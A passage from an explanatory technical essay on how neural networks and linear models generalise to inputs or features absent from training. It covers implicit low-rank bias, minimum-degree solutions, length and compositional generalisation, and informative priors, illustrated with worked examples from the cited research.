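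A small change to the 2×2 table separates the two goals. Replace the 1 in the top-left corner with 1/2. The squared nuclear norm becomes

2.25 + x² + 2|x/2 − 1|,

which is smallest at x = 1/2, where the nuclear norm is 2. A table of rank one needs x = 2, so that the second row is twice the first, and its nuclear norm is 2.5. Gradient flow on two factors that start at the same tiny multiple of the identity ends close to x = 2. It therefore finds the low-rank table and not the one with the smallest nuclear norm.

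Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, analyse the extreme case, in which the known corner is 0. Both the Frobenius norm and the nuclear norm are then smallest at x = 0. But if the determinant of the table is positive when training starts, gradient flow on balanced factors keeps it positive, so the known corner entry times x must stay above the product of the other two entries. As the training error falls to zero, that product approaches 1 and the known corner entry approaches 0, so x and every norm of the matrix grow without limit.

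Arora and colleagues trace the preference for low rank to the speed at which singular values grow. With N factors, the speed is proportional to

σ^(2 − 2/N),

where σ is the current singular value. With one matrix the exponent is zero, so the size of a singular value doesn't affect its speed. With two factors, a singular value of 0.01 grows 100 times more slowly than a singular value of 1 under the same pull from the data. With three factors it grows about 460 times more slowly. A few large singular values can therefore fit the data before the small ones have grown much.

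These results don't contradict Huang and colleagues' theorem, which is about the direction of the weights when classification training continues indefinitely. In their task, the nuclear norm and low rank also both favour the correct language. The smallest nuclear norm gives it a lead of 0.58, and a two-row table of rank one would give it a lead of 1. The lead after a limited number of training steps may differ from both.

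### Large initial weights weaken the effect

With squared error, the solution also depends on how large the factors are at the start. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, work this out exactly for a simpler model in which each weight is a difference of two squares,

wⱼ = pⱼ² − qⱼ².

Every pⱼ and qⱼ starts at the same value α, so every weight wⱼ starts at zero whatever α is. After gradient flow has fitted the data, the weights for a single training input x are

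wⱼ = 2α² sinh(νxⱼ),

where sinh(z) = (e^z − e^(−z))/2 and the number ν takes whatever value fits the target. For the input (2, 1) with target 1, this gives:

| Initial size α | Final weights |
|---|---|
| 1 | (0.400, 0.199) |
| 0.1 | (0.467, 0.067) |
| 0.01 | (0.496, 0.007) |

With a large α, the result is close to (0.4, 0.2), the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm. As α shrinks, the result approaches (0.5, 0), which has the smallest sum of absolute weights. Woodworth and colleagues show that a moderately large α is enough to get close to the first limit, but getting equally close to the second can require an exponentially small α. They suggest that this makes the small-α limit hard to reach in experiments on matrix factorisation.

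This model doesn't fill in weights for features that are never active. If xⱼ is zero, then sinh(νxⱼ) is zero, and the weight stays at zero for every α. Each weight has its own pair of numbers, so training one weight can't change another. Filling in a weight requires factors that several weights share.

In a factorised matrix, large initial factors weaken the link between entries. Correcting an error at one entry changes another entry in the same row in proportion to the dot product of the rows of B that correspond to the two columns. If the rows of each factor start out long and at right angles to one another, these dot products start at zero. Long rows need to turn only slightly to fit the data, so their dot products stay small compared with their squared lengths. Each entry then trains almost separately, as in a direct model, and a missing entry stays close to its initial value. With tiny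 initial factors, the rows must grow many times longer to fit the data, and they line up with one another as they do.

Woodworth and colleagues also show the transition in experiments with factorised matrices and nonlinear networks. For some factorised matrices, they show that wider factors can produce the direct model's behaviour even when the initial weights are small.

### Natural gradient descent removes the effect

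Changing the optimiser tests the explanation more directly, because the model and the data can stay the same. Natural gradient descent rescales each step using the Fisher information, so the step depends on how the model's outputs change and not on how the model is parameterised. With infinitely small steps, W follows the same path whether the model trains it directly or as a product of factors, as long as the factors can still move W in every direction.

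For matrix completion, Kerekes and colleagues prove that ordinary gradient flow on W follows this same path. The known entries move to their targets, and the missing entries stay at their initial values. In the 2×2 table, x would therefore stay near 0 if it started there, even in a factorised model.

In experiments with matrices of rank 5, ordinary gradient descent on products of two or more matrices found low-rank solutions and predicted the missing entries well from few known ones. Natural gradient descent on the same products failed to predict the missing entries, and an extensive search over its settings found none that worked.

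A product of random matrices is already close to low rank, so Kerekes and colleagues tested whether the starting point explained the difference between deeper and shallower models. They built each factor of a two-layer or three-layer model by multiplying several random matrices, so the model started like a deeper one but trained like a shallow one. Changing the starting point had a negligible effect on the predictions, so the difference came from training.

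Natural gradient descent also failed on a sparse classification problem with 1,000 features, of which only 20 mattered. With fewer examples than features, its accuracy was no better than chance. Ordinary gradient descent reached up to 90% accuracy in a model whose weights were each a product of two or three numbers. Averaging the Fisher information over a much larger sample of inputs improved natural gradient descent, but it still did worse than ordinary gradient descent. Kerekes and colleagues do not conclude that natural gradient descent always generalises badly, since its bias may suit other problems better.

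### Connections between items that never occur together

Factorisation alone may not determine whether a deep language model fills in missing connections. Suppose the training data pair A with B and B with C, but never A with C. A lookup table stores 1 for each known pair and 0 for A and C. If we keep only the table's strongest direction, it becomes a product of two narrow factors. A and B then score 0.50 and A and C score 0.35, so the narrow version has filled in a connection between two items that share a neighbour.

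*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of storing facts. In what the paper calls associative memory, each item's embedding is arbitrary, and a separate matrix in the middle of the model records which items occur together. In geometric memory, the embeddings reflect the connections between items, so the dot product of two embeddings indicates how many steps apart the items are, even if they never occurred together.

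Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested Transformers on a large graph in which many separate paths of equal length lead out from a central point. The model memorised every individual connection in both directions, and practised writing out some of the full paths from the centre to their end points. It was then given the end points of other paths, which it had seen only as separate connections. To choose the first step from the centre, a model with a lookup table would have to trace the whole path back from its end. The researchers argue that the time needed to learn to chain so many lookups without step-by-step guidance should grow exponentially with the length of the path. Yet the Transformers succeeded on very large graphs, as did Mamba, a different kind of sequence model. Geometric memory would explain this, because it turns the chain of lookups into a comparison of distances.

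A deep model could fit the individual connections with either kind of memory, so something in training must favour the geometric one. Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that the familiar pressures don't explain the preference:

- The geometry appears even when the model trains only on individual connections and never on whole paths.
- It appears when the model is wide enough that nothing forces a low rank.
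- It appears even when it is harder to find than a lookup table and takes just as much information to store.

They then removed the middle layers, which leaves a two-layer model similar to Node2Vec, an older method for embedding graphs. This model can't keep a separate lookup table, and its embeddings had an even clearer geometry than the Transformers' embeddings. The researchers found that minimising this model's cross-entropy loss biases the embeddings toward the graph's strongest directions, even without a limit on rank or an added penalty. It is still not known why a Transformer that could use a lookup table develops a similar geometry.

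## What nonlinear models learn when an input never varied

A linear model has a separate weight for each feature, so the training data don't determine the weight of a feature that never varied. A neural network's output can also depend on combinations of features, such as whether two switches are in the same position. If one switch never moved during training, a rule about the pair can fit the data exactly as well as a rule about the other switch alone.

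In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study such cases with inputs made up of +1s and −1s. They withhold part of the input space, for example every input whose first entry is −1, and train a model on the other inputs until it fits them. The model's outputs on the withheld inputs depend only on its design and the training procedure.

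Suppose the target is the product x₁x₂, and x₁ is 1 throughout training. On the training inputs the product equals x₂, and that is what most of the models they studied learn:

| x₁ | x₂ | Target x₁x₂ | Learned x₂ | In training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | Yes |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | No |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | No |

The model is wrong on every input with x₁ = −1. Other functions also fit the training data, including any mixture (1 − α)x₂ + αx₁x₂. When x₁ is −1, the mixture equals (1 − 2α)x₂, so it gets every label wrong if α is below ½ and every label right if α is above ½. Abbe and colleagues call α the leakage.

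### Minimum-degree solutions

Any function of ±1 inputs is a sum of products of distinct inputs, each with its own coefficient, plus a constant. The majority vote of three voters, for example, is

½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃).

The degree of a product is the number of inputs in it. Among the functions that fit the training data, the minimum-degree solution has the smallest sum of squared coefficients on products of the highest degree. If several functions tie, it is the one with the smallest sum at the next degree down, and so on.

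Suppose voters 1 and 2 never both vote no in the training data. Then (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) is always zero, which means that x₁x₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1. Substituting this into the majority formula removes the product of three inputs and gives the minimum-degree solution,

½(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃).

If voters 1 and 2 both vote no, this equals 2x₃ − 1, so the output is positive whenever voter 3 votes yes, even though two of the three voted no.

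Like the minimum-norm rule, the minimum-degree rule leaves out whatever the data do not require and has a unique solution. If two inputs are always equal and the target is their sum, the minimum-degree solution gives them equal coefficients, as the minimum-norm solution did for the two thermometers.

Minimising the plain sum of squared coefficients would give x₂ and x₁x₂ a coefficient of ½ each, so the output would be zero whenever x₁ is −1. The minimum-degree rule instead gives x₂ the whole coefficient.

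A random features model connects the two rules. It is a network with a random, fixed first layer, and training changes only the last layer. Gradient descent from zero finds the smallest last-layer weights that fit the data, but a typical random feature responds only weakly to any particular product of k inputs. With d inputs in total, a coefficient c on such a product adds roughly c²dᵏ to the squared norm of the weights. For the mixture above, the total is

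(1 − α)²d + α²d²,

which is smallest at α = 1/(d + 1). (This assumes the same constant of proportionality for both degrees.) With 15 inputs α is about 0.06, and it approaches zero as d grows. For this model, the minimum-degree solution is therefore a smallest-norm solution in which products of more inputs cost more.

### Which models behave this way

Abbe and colleagues prove the result for random features models when the target depends on a fixed number of inputs while the numbers of features and inputs grow without limit. The proof requires an activation function (the nonlinear step in each unit) that responds to products of every relevant degree, which ReLU does not. When the target was x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₄x₅x₆ and x₁ was always 1 in training, a ReLU model replaced the first product with x₂x₃ but split the second equally between x₄x₅x₆ and x₁x₄x₅x₆.

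They also prove it for diagonal linear networks, where each weight is a product of two or more numbers, and for two-layer fully connected linear networks. The targets here are linear and one input is always 1, so the constant can come from the offset, the frozen input, or both. When the initial weights are small, the last layer's offset changes at full speed from the first step, while the other weights change slowly at first because their gradients are multiplied by small numbers. The offset therefore supplies almost the whole constant, whereas a penalty on all the weights would split it between the offset and the frozen input. The proof for two-layer networks also needs a condition on the relative sizes of the initial weights. For deeper networks the result is a conjecture, supported by an experiment with four layers.

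The evidence for Transformers is experimental. Abbe and colleagues trained 12-layer Transformers on all the permitted inputs of length 15 and averaged the results over ten runs. When the target was x₁x₂ and x₁ and x₂ were never both −1 in training, the models learned a function very close to x₁ + x₂ − 1. That function equals −3 on the withheld inputs, where the correct answer is 1.

The tendency to learn the minimum-degree solution is weaker in several settings. Fully connected networks with four hidden layers learned a mixture, and larger learning rates increased the leakage, though it stayed below ½ at every rate tested. When the target was a product of four inputs, one of them frozen, and there were no other inputs, the Transformer almost recovered the true function. Adding a few irrelevant inputs brought the minimum-degree solution back.

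The Transformers in the main experiments let every position attend to every other. Most language models use causal attention, in which each position attends only to itself and earlier ones. With causal attention and no information about position, the leakage depended on the positions of the two relevant inputs among the 16. It was 0.55 for the first two inputs with the first frozen, 0.47 for the last two with the last frozen, and at most 0.15 in the other six cases. A leakage of 0.55 gives an output of only −0.1x₂ on the withheld inputs, which has the right sign but a tenth of the right size. When the model also had position information, the largest leakage was 0.17.

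### Inputs with more than two values

The minimum-degree rule is less reliable when inputs can take more than two values. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, prove that random features models still approach a solution of the lowest possible degree if the random first-layer weights are small enough. With the usual size of weights, they give a counterexample. The target is the constant 1, x₁ is always 1 in training, and the other inputs each take at least three values. With the activation function (1 + z)², the model approaches

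(2/5)x₁ + 3/5

instead of 1, so its output falls to 0.2 when x₁ is −1. In a simulation with 15 inputs the two coefficients were 0.37 and 0.62. A sigmoid activation gave 0.01 and 0.99, close to the minimum-degree solution.

Pushkin and colleagues also trained a Transformer on inputs of −1, 0 and 1. The target was x₁x₂, and at least one of the two inputs was always 1 in training. The Transformer's final coefficients were close to those of

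½(x₁ + x₂ − x₁² + x₁x₂ − x₂² + x₁²x₂²),

which has degree four, whereas the minimum-degree solution is again x₁ + x₂ − 1. On the withheld inputs the functions compare as follows:

| x₁ and x₂ | Target | Minimum-degree solution | Transformer (approximately) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| One 0, one −1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Both −1 | 1 | −3 | −1 |

For these three input values, the degree-four formula equals the smaller of x₁ and x₂, which is also a simple rule despite its high degree. The Transformer's errors are smaller than those of the minimum-degree solution in every row.

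### Why longer inputs cause failures

Researchers often train a model on short problems and test it on longer ones, such as sums of numbers with more digits. If +1 stands for an empty position, the later positions are always +1 in training, and the minimum-degree solution ignores them. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* that a random features model whose trained weights start at zero fails on longer inputs whenever the target depends on a position that was always empty in training.

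Take the target 4x₁ + 3x₂ with x₂ always 1 in training. The minimum-degree solution is 4x₁ + 3, which is off by 6 when x₂ is −1. Now suppose the model receives only the combination 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂. To fit the training data it must multiply this by 5, which gives exactly the target. The second position gets the right weight because the model's design ties it to the first. (In the paper's version the model also receives a second combination, 0.6x₁ − 0.8x₂, but then it could separate the two positions again and would drop x₂.)

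Position embeddings, the numbers that encode where each token is, can tie positions together in a similar way. In a simplified attention model with absolute embeddings, each pair of positions has its own attention weight. Chen and colleagues prove that, as the initial weights shrink towards zero, the weights between positions beyond the training length also go to zero. This holds even though the attention matrix is a product of two factors, because training never changes the parts of the factors that belong to those positions. With relative embeddings, each weight applies to a distance, such as "two places back", so longer inputs reuse the weights learned from shorter ones. The model then succeeds on longer inputs exactly when the target requires only weights that training adjusted.

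Relative distances don't help when the distance between matching digits varies, as it does between "1 + 1234" and "123 + 123". Chen and colleagues therefore designed an embedding that compares each token's distance from markers such as the plus sign. They trained Transformers to copy strings of one to five symbols. The models failed on six to ten symbols with ordinary relative embeddings but succeeded with the new one. After 200,000 training steps on four-digit addition, models with the new embedding also added five-digit numbers with nearly perfect accuracy.

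Failures can occur even when every position was active at some point. Suppose the target is the product of three inputs, which depends on whether the number of −1s is odd or even, and training inputs contain at most one −1. The minimum-degree solution is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2:

| Number of −1s | Target | Minimum-degree solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | −3 |
| 3 | −1 | −5 |

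Abbe and colleagues prove that if each training example has at most r inputs equal to −1, exactly one function of degree r or less fits the training data. When the target is the product of k inputs and k is greater than r, this function's average squared error over all possible examples is larger than the square of the binomial coefficient C(k − 1, r). For the product of 15 inputs, with r equal to six, the bound is about nine million. A real network can do better by also learning some terms of degree higher than r. In their experiment with 15 inputs, a fully connected network learned less of the full product when its training examples contained fewer −1s.

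### A symmetry penalty and training in order of complexity

One remedy is to penalise solutions that lack a symmetry the target should have. Abbe and colleagues tested this on the sum of all products of three neighbouring variables, with 15 variables arranged in a circle. They withheld from training all examples in which the first three variables are −1. In those examples x₁x₂x₃ is −1, but the minimum-degree solution replaces it with 7, giving a squared error of 64. One example in eight is of this kind, so the average squared error over all examples is 8. An ordinary Transformer's measured error was 8.14.

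They then added a penalty on the squared difference between the model's output for an input and its output for a randomly reordered copy. The error fell to 0.95 because the Transformer mostly recovered the missing product. The penalty was rough because it favoured functions that no reordering changes, while the target stays the same only under some reorderings, such as moving every input one place around the circle. This method also requires someone to suspect a symmetry first.

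Their other proposal uses the tendency towards low-degree functions to speed up learning. The network trains first on inputs with few −1s, then on inputs with more. At each stage it can fit the data with a function of limited degree, which already contains parts of the solution for the next stage. A fully connected network trained in this order learned the product of 30 inputs, which the same network failed to learn without the ordering, even from 100,000 examples. Training must eventually include inputs of every complexity, so the method reduces the number of examples required but doesn't make a model succeed on inputs longer than any it trained on.

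### New combinations of familiar parts

Sometimes every part of an input is familiar and only the combination is new, as with a pink elephant. In *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) work out how minimum-norm models handle such inputs. They study kernel models in which the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many parts they share. These models have features for single parts and, usually, for combinations of parts.

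Their main theorem is that the output for a new input is a sum of values, one for each of its parts or combinations of parts that occurred in training. When inputs have two parts, the feature specific to a new pair was never active in training, so it adds nothing, and the output is the sum of the two parts' values.

This can work well for addition. Each input is a pair of symbols standing for integers from −4 to 4, and the target is their sum. The training set contains every pair with at least one 0. Suppose the features for the two numbers each account for 40% of the representation, and the feature for the exact pair accounts for the other 20%.

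1. The training pair (3, 0) must score 3. The smallest weights divide this score in the ratio 40 to 20, so "3 in first place" gets 2 and the pair (3, 0) gets 1. (The value of 0 is zero, because its positive and negative partners cancel.)
2. In the same way, "4 in second place" gets 2.67 of its 4.
3. The new pair (3, 4) therefore scores 2 + 2.67 = 4.67 instead of 7.

Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak, because part of each training score came from a feature that is useless for new pairs. Every new sum shrinks to the same fraction of its true value, here 2/3. If the training set contains every pair with at least one −1, 0 or 1, the fraction rises to 0.86 and (3, 4) scores 6. Without pair features the sums would be exact, but the model could learn only additive tasks.

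The model cannot learn to recognise which items belong to the same group. Let A and C belong to one group and D and F to another, and suppose that the pairs (A, C), (D, F), (A, F) and (D, C) are all new. Since each score is a sum of two values,

score(A, C) + score(D, F) = score(A, F) + score(D, C).

The left side should be positive, because both pairs match, and the right side should be negative. No choice of values gets all four pairs right. Ranking items is still possible, because you can tell whether A is larger than D by subtracting the value of D from the value of A.

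A model can also fail at a task that is solvable in principle. In one task, a context signal determines which of two features decides the label. The training data contain every pairing of a context with a feature, so the model could assign values to these pairings that label new inputs correctly. But in the hardest version, context alone predicts two thirds of the training labels. The model got either all of the new inputs right or none, depending on how strongly its kernel represents each kind of combination.

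Lippl and Stachenfeld found similar behaviour in convolutional networks, residual networks and Vision Transformers trained on pairs or triples of images. The networks' outputs for new sums were too small, but less so when the training set was larger. On the context task, the networks scored above chance on the two easier versions and below chance on the hardest.

### Tests on larger models

Large image models seem to rely partly on sums of parts. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) found that the representations in three families of pretrained models, CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, partly split into a separate component for each concept. Models with a clearer split did better on unseen combinations. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) also found a partial split in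 pretrained models, but none generalised as perfectly as a complete split would allow.

Transformers can generalise much better when they write out intermediate steps. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) tested models on new combinations of functions they had learned. Even with only two functions to combine, models that answered directly ranged from near-perfect accuracy to 0%, depending on whether the training combinations included equivalents of the test combinations. Models that worked step by step were more robust, though their accuracy still varied when the number of functions changed. Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, offer a partial explanation. For the product of T inputs, their bound on the error grows exponentially with T for a direct answer but only linearly with intermediate steps. The bound assumes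 an idealised learner that finds solutions with small weights that tolerate small changes.

*To See the Unseen* (Lazić, Fowl and colleagues, 2026) tested small Transformers on logic problems whose variable names never occurred in training. The models failed, partly because they had learned never to output those names. Adding a mechanism for copying names from the problem helped when only one name was new and the training data used many different names, but not when all the names were new. The vectors for the unused names had become almost identical, so the model couldn't tell them apart. Weight decay shrinks the random differences between such vectors, while training pushes them all in nearly the same direction to make unused names unlikely. Freezing every name's vector at its random initial value kept the vectors distinct and fixed the failure.

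The open-weight Gemma 3 models have 99 tokens that their developers deliberately left unused. Lazić and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between these tokens' vectors, which would be 1 if they all pointed the same way. In the smallest model, with one billion parameters, it was 0.78, compared with 0.09 for ordinary tokens. In the largest, with 27 billion, it was 0.24, compared with 0.01. When they fine-tuned the smallest model on logic problems, it took about 500 steps to reach 90% accuracy with letters or adjectives as names, and about 5,000 with the unused tokens.

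## Correcting the weights with new data or a different penalty

In the running example, the maximum-margin classifier gives the second feature a weight of zero, but the true weight is 2. Labelled examples that contain the feature can correct the error. Without them, a different penalty on the weights can give a better guess than zero.

### Adding an example that the classifier gets wrong

The true rule, (1, 2), gives the point (1, −1) a score of −1, so its label is −. The current classifier, (1, 0), gives it a score of 1 and the wrong label. Adding the point to the training data creates a new condition:

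−(w₁ − w₂) ≥ 1, which means w₂ ≥ w₁ + 1.

The two old points still require w₁ ≥ 1. The shortest weights that meet both conditions are the true weights, (1, 2). The margin falls from 1 to about 0.45.

One point recovers the weight exactly here only because its true score is −1. A label shows which side of the boundary a point is on, but not how far away it is. If the added point is (1, −z) with label −, the maximum-margin weight on the second feature is 2/z, which is 1 for z = 2 and 3.3 for z = 0.6. Two points close to the true boundary, on opposite sides, are more reliable. Adding (1, −0.4) with label + and (1, −0.6) with label − gives the weight vector (5, 10), which has the same direction as (1, 2).

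Adding (3, −1) with label + changes nothing, because the current classifier already gives it a score of 3. As with the easy points at (5, 1) earlier, making the feature active is not enough. The added examples must include some that the current classifier gets wrong or gets right by too little. (Gradient training does respond a little to easy points, as it did to (1, 1).)

### Regression needs only exact targets

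In regression, an easy example with an exact target is as useful as a hard one, as (5, 1) with target 7 showed earlier.

When several features are unseen, however, one example fixes only one combination of their weights. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows that adding a correct, noise-free example can then increase the error of the minimum-norm solution. We can adapt the paper's example by giving the running example a third feature, which is also never active in the original training data and has a true weight of 0. The new training input is (0, 1, 1) with target 2. The minimum-norm solution splits the 2 equally, giving weights (1, 1, 1). The error in the second weight falls from 2 to 1, but the error in the third rises from 0 to 1. If the second feature has a variance of 1 in use and the third a variance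 of 10, the average squared error rises from 4 to 11.

Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the error cannot rise if inputs in use vary equally in all directions, or if the enlarged training set covers every direction. Otherwise, they propose finding the solutions that fit all the examples and choosing the one whose predictions on unlabelled inputs are closest to the old model's. In the example, this gives weights of about (1, 1.82, 0.18) and an error of 0.36. The third feature gets little weight because it varies a lot, so changing its weight would change many predictions.

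They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training, which adds images altered to fool the network. This lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 95.2% to 87.3%. With their method and 500,000 unlabelled images, accuracy on ordinary images was 91.8%, and accuracy on altered images rose from 45.8% to 58.5%. The unlabelled images probably account for some of the gain, since they also raised the accuracy of ordinary training from 95.2% to 96.4%.

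### When the weight depends on one label

A weight that depends on a single example is only as reliable as that example's label. If someone mislabels (1, −1) as +, the classifier stays at (1, 0), which fits the data perfectly, so nothing reveals the mistake. If someone instead adds (1, 1) and mislabels it as −, the solution becomes (1, −2), and accuracy on round Gaussian inputs falls from 65% to 30%.

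Adding both the correct (1, −1) and the mislabelled (1, 1) makes the conflict visible, because no weights meet all the conditions. Support vector machines usually handle such cases by minimising

½‖w‖² + C × (total shortfall of the training scores below 1).

No example's coefficient in the dual form can then exceed C. This cap weakens good corrections as well as bad ones. With C = 1, adding only the mislabelled example (1, 1) gives weights of (1, −1) instead of (1, −2), and adding only the correctly labelled example (1, −1) gives (1, 1) instead of (1, 2). Adding several examples with independently checked labels is safer than adding one.

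Enough label noise can make a classifier more robust. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (2021) studies classifiers trained to keep a margin even when inputs change slightly. With a few flipped labels, the data remained separable and training still reached the maximum-margin solution. Once so many labels were flipped that no classifier could satisfy every margin constraint, the resulting classifier made fewer errors on altered inputs than the maximum-margin classifier trained on clean labels.

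### A penalty that links the weights

If no labelled examples contain the feature, knowledge about how weights relate to one another can take their place. The change is to replace the squared length of w with

wᵀS⁻¹w,

where S is a table with a row and a column for each feature. Its diagonal entries are the expected squared sizes of the weights, and its other entries are the expected products of pairs of weights. In Bayesian terms, S is the covariance of a Gaussian prior centred on zero.

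With two weights of typical size 1 and a correlation of r, the penalty works out as

w₁² + (w₂ − r w₁)² / (1 − r²).

The training scores in the running example depend only on w₁, so setting w₂ = r w₁ makes the second term zero without changing those scores. A correlation of 0.8 therefore gives weights of (1, 0.8), which have a penalty of 1, compared with 2.78 for (1, 0).

The same step works for any number of never-active features:

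w_unseen = S_us S_ss⁻¹ w_seen,

where S_ss is the part of S that covers the seen features and S_us is the part that links unseen features to seen ones. If S_us is zero, the unseen weights are zero. The ordinary zero weight is thus the special case with no assumed link.

Ordinary software can find this solution if the features are mixed first. For a correlation of 0.8, the new features are x₁ + 0.8x₂ and 0.6x₂. The second gets zero weight because it is never active in training. The first gets a weight of 1, so the score is x₁ + 0.8x₂.

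The link reduces the squared error of the second weight from 4 to 1.44 and raises accuracy on round Gaussian inputs from 65% to 86%. If S also specifies that the second weight is typically twice as large as the first, the guess for the second weight becomes 1.6. Data can still override the link, since adding the training example (1, −1) with label − gives the weights (1, 2), as before.

A wrong link can be worse than none. Suppose the classifier may face many different rules, whose two weights both have a typical size of 1 and a true correlation of ρ. If S assumes 0.8, the average squared error in the second weight is 1.64 − 1.6ρ:

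| True correlation | Error with a link of 0.8 | Error with zero weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1.64 | 1 |
| −0.8 | 2.92 | 1 |

The link helps as long as the true correlation is more than half the assumed one.

### Learning the links from related tasks

Raina, Ng and Koller (2006), in *Constructing Informative Priors using Transfer Learning*, estimate S for text classifiers. If "moon" and "rocket" usually support the same label in other classification tasks, a classifier that has seen only "moon" can also give weight to "rocket". Their method has three stages:

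1. For a sample of word pairs, train many small classifiers on other tasks, each using only five words, and average the product of the two weights. A correction removes the part due to the random choice of training documents.
2. Learn to predict these averages from facts about the words, such as how often they occur together in English text and whether they are synonyms. This fills in pairs that no other task contains.
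3. Adjust the table so that the penalty is never negative. Separate estimates can contradict one another, for example by linking A to B and B to C strongly while linking A to C negatively.

They tested this on ten tasks made from pairs of online newsgroups, building S for each task from the other nine. About a quarter of the words in each task occurred in none of the others. The links reduced test error by 20–40% compared with a penalty that treated all weights alike. A version that adjusted only the expected size of each weight, without links, did barely better than the plain penalty. S built from the newsgroups still reduced error by 10–19%, depending on the topic, on 50 tasks made from web pages with ten training documents each.

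The links never increased the error on the newsgroup tasks, but one of the smallest gains was in telling cryptography from computer graphics. "Code" and "computer" usually support the same label in the other tasks, but here they probably support opposite ones.

### Links from unlabelled text

Unlabelled documents can also link words missing from the training data to words that appear in it. Blitzer, Foster and Kakade (2011), in *Domain Adaptation with Coupled Subspaces*, predict star ratings for kitchen appliances from rated book reviews. The phrase "a breeze" is praise for an appliance but may never occur in the book reviews. But in unrated appliance reviews, it occurs alongside words like "excellent", which book reviewers also use.

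The method splits the features into two groups and finds the combinations of features in each group that best predict the other group. It then trains on those combinations, so features in the same combination share a weight. If a combination contained "excellent" and "a breeze" in equal parts, training on "excellent" alone would give both the same weight, as a correlation of 1 would.

With the coupled method, features absent from the labelled data accounted for 9.5% of the squared weight on average in the review tasks, and 32% in part-of-speech tagging. A model trained on book reviews gave positive weight to "works great" and negative weight to "broke". When product types shared little vocabulary, the coupled method consistently had a lower error than the ordinary method.

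The theory behind it assumes that one linear rule works for both kinds of review and that the combinations lose little information about the rating. The first assumption was roughly true for books and kitchen appliances. A model trained on both had a squared error of 1.38 on books, compared with 1.35 for one trained on books alone. If a new feature has no link to anything the two kinds of review share, no amount of labelled book reviews can determine its weight.

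### Descriptions, earlier studies and language models

Descriptions of the features can also help correct the weights. Krupka and Tishby (2007), in *Incorporating Prior Knowledge on Features into Learning*, use each pixel's position and assume that neighbouring pixels have similar weights, which improved handwritten digit recognition. Under this assumption, a dead pixel would take its weight from its neighbours.

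Other methods predict only how relevant each feature is. Lee, Chatalbashev and colleagues learn this from related tasks in *Learning a Meta-Level Prior for Feature Relevance from Multiple Related Tasks*. Relevance alone cannot correct the weight of a feature that was never active in training, because it indicates how large the weight may be but not its sign, so the best guess remains zero.

*Penalised regression with multiple sources of prior effects* (2022) starts from weights estimated in related studies and rescales them to suit the new data. According to the paper, these weights can be misleading when features are correlated, because the earlier study's penalty affects how weight is divided among those features.

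*Pre-Train Your Loss* (2022) describes a penalty for neural networks that uses both the weights learned in earlier training and a covariance showing which changes to those weights did little harm. The paper found that this penalty consistently did better than one with the same centre that treated all directions alike. However, *Transfer Learning with Informative Priors* (2024) reports that simple baselines perform better than earlier work had suggested, so the advantage of elaborate penalties may be smaller than it looked.

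Language models can score a feature's relevance from its name. In *Learning When to Trust LLM Priors*, Zhang, Sagan and colleagues (2026) use these scores to adjust the penalties in several kinds of model. They try several strengths of adjustment, including zero, which ignores the scores, and combine the resulting models according to their accuracy on held-out parts of the training data. The combination is guaranteed to do about as well as the best mixture of these models. Deliberately misleading scores lost most of their influence.

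Held-out training data cannot check the weight of a never-active feature, however, because the feature is zero there too. An indirect test is to remove every example that contains a particular active feature, predict that feature's weight from the links, and compare the prediction with the weight learned from all the data. If the links predict poorly for many active features, there is little reason to trust them for never-active ones.

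### Priors that shrink weights in untested directions

Bayesian neural networks have a different problem, the random weights that they give to dead pixels. Izmailov and colleagues designed a prior that makes these weights small. For the first layer it has covariance

αΣ + εI,

where Σ is the covariance of the training inputs, α sets the overall scale and ε is a small positive number. Directions in which the inputs varied a lot can have large weights. A direction in which they never varied has a weight variance of only ε. The prior doesn't use the labels. For convolutional networks, Σ describes small image patches instead of whole images.

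In the running example, Σ has diagonal entries 2 and 0. With α = 0.5 and ε = 0.0001, the first weight has a standard deviation of about 1 and the second 0.01.

For a convolutional network on MNIST, the prior raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 32.7% to 58.3%, and under impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, from 90.7% to 96.5%. It also helped fully connected networks on MNIST and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, where the Bayesian average became competitive with an ensemble of ten ordinary networks. On CIFAR-10 photos with altered contrast, the Bayesian average still did worse than a single network trained with a penalty.

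The prior helped little with brightness and fog corruptions on MNIST. Both shift the average pixel value, and adding c to every pixel shifts a convolutional filter's output by c times the sum of its weights. Izmailov and colleagues therefore tried a second prior that pulls this sum towards zero. It greatly improved accuracy under brightness and fog, but not under Gaussian noise.

Neither prior identifies which features matter. In one experiment, ten added pixels revealed the digit during training but not at test time. The covariance prior lowered a fully connected network's accuracy from 90.8% to 87.0%, because those pixels varied a lot in training, so the prior allowed them large weights.

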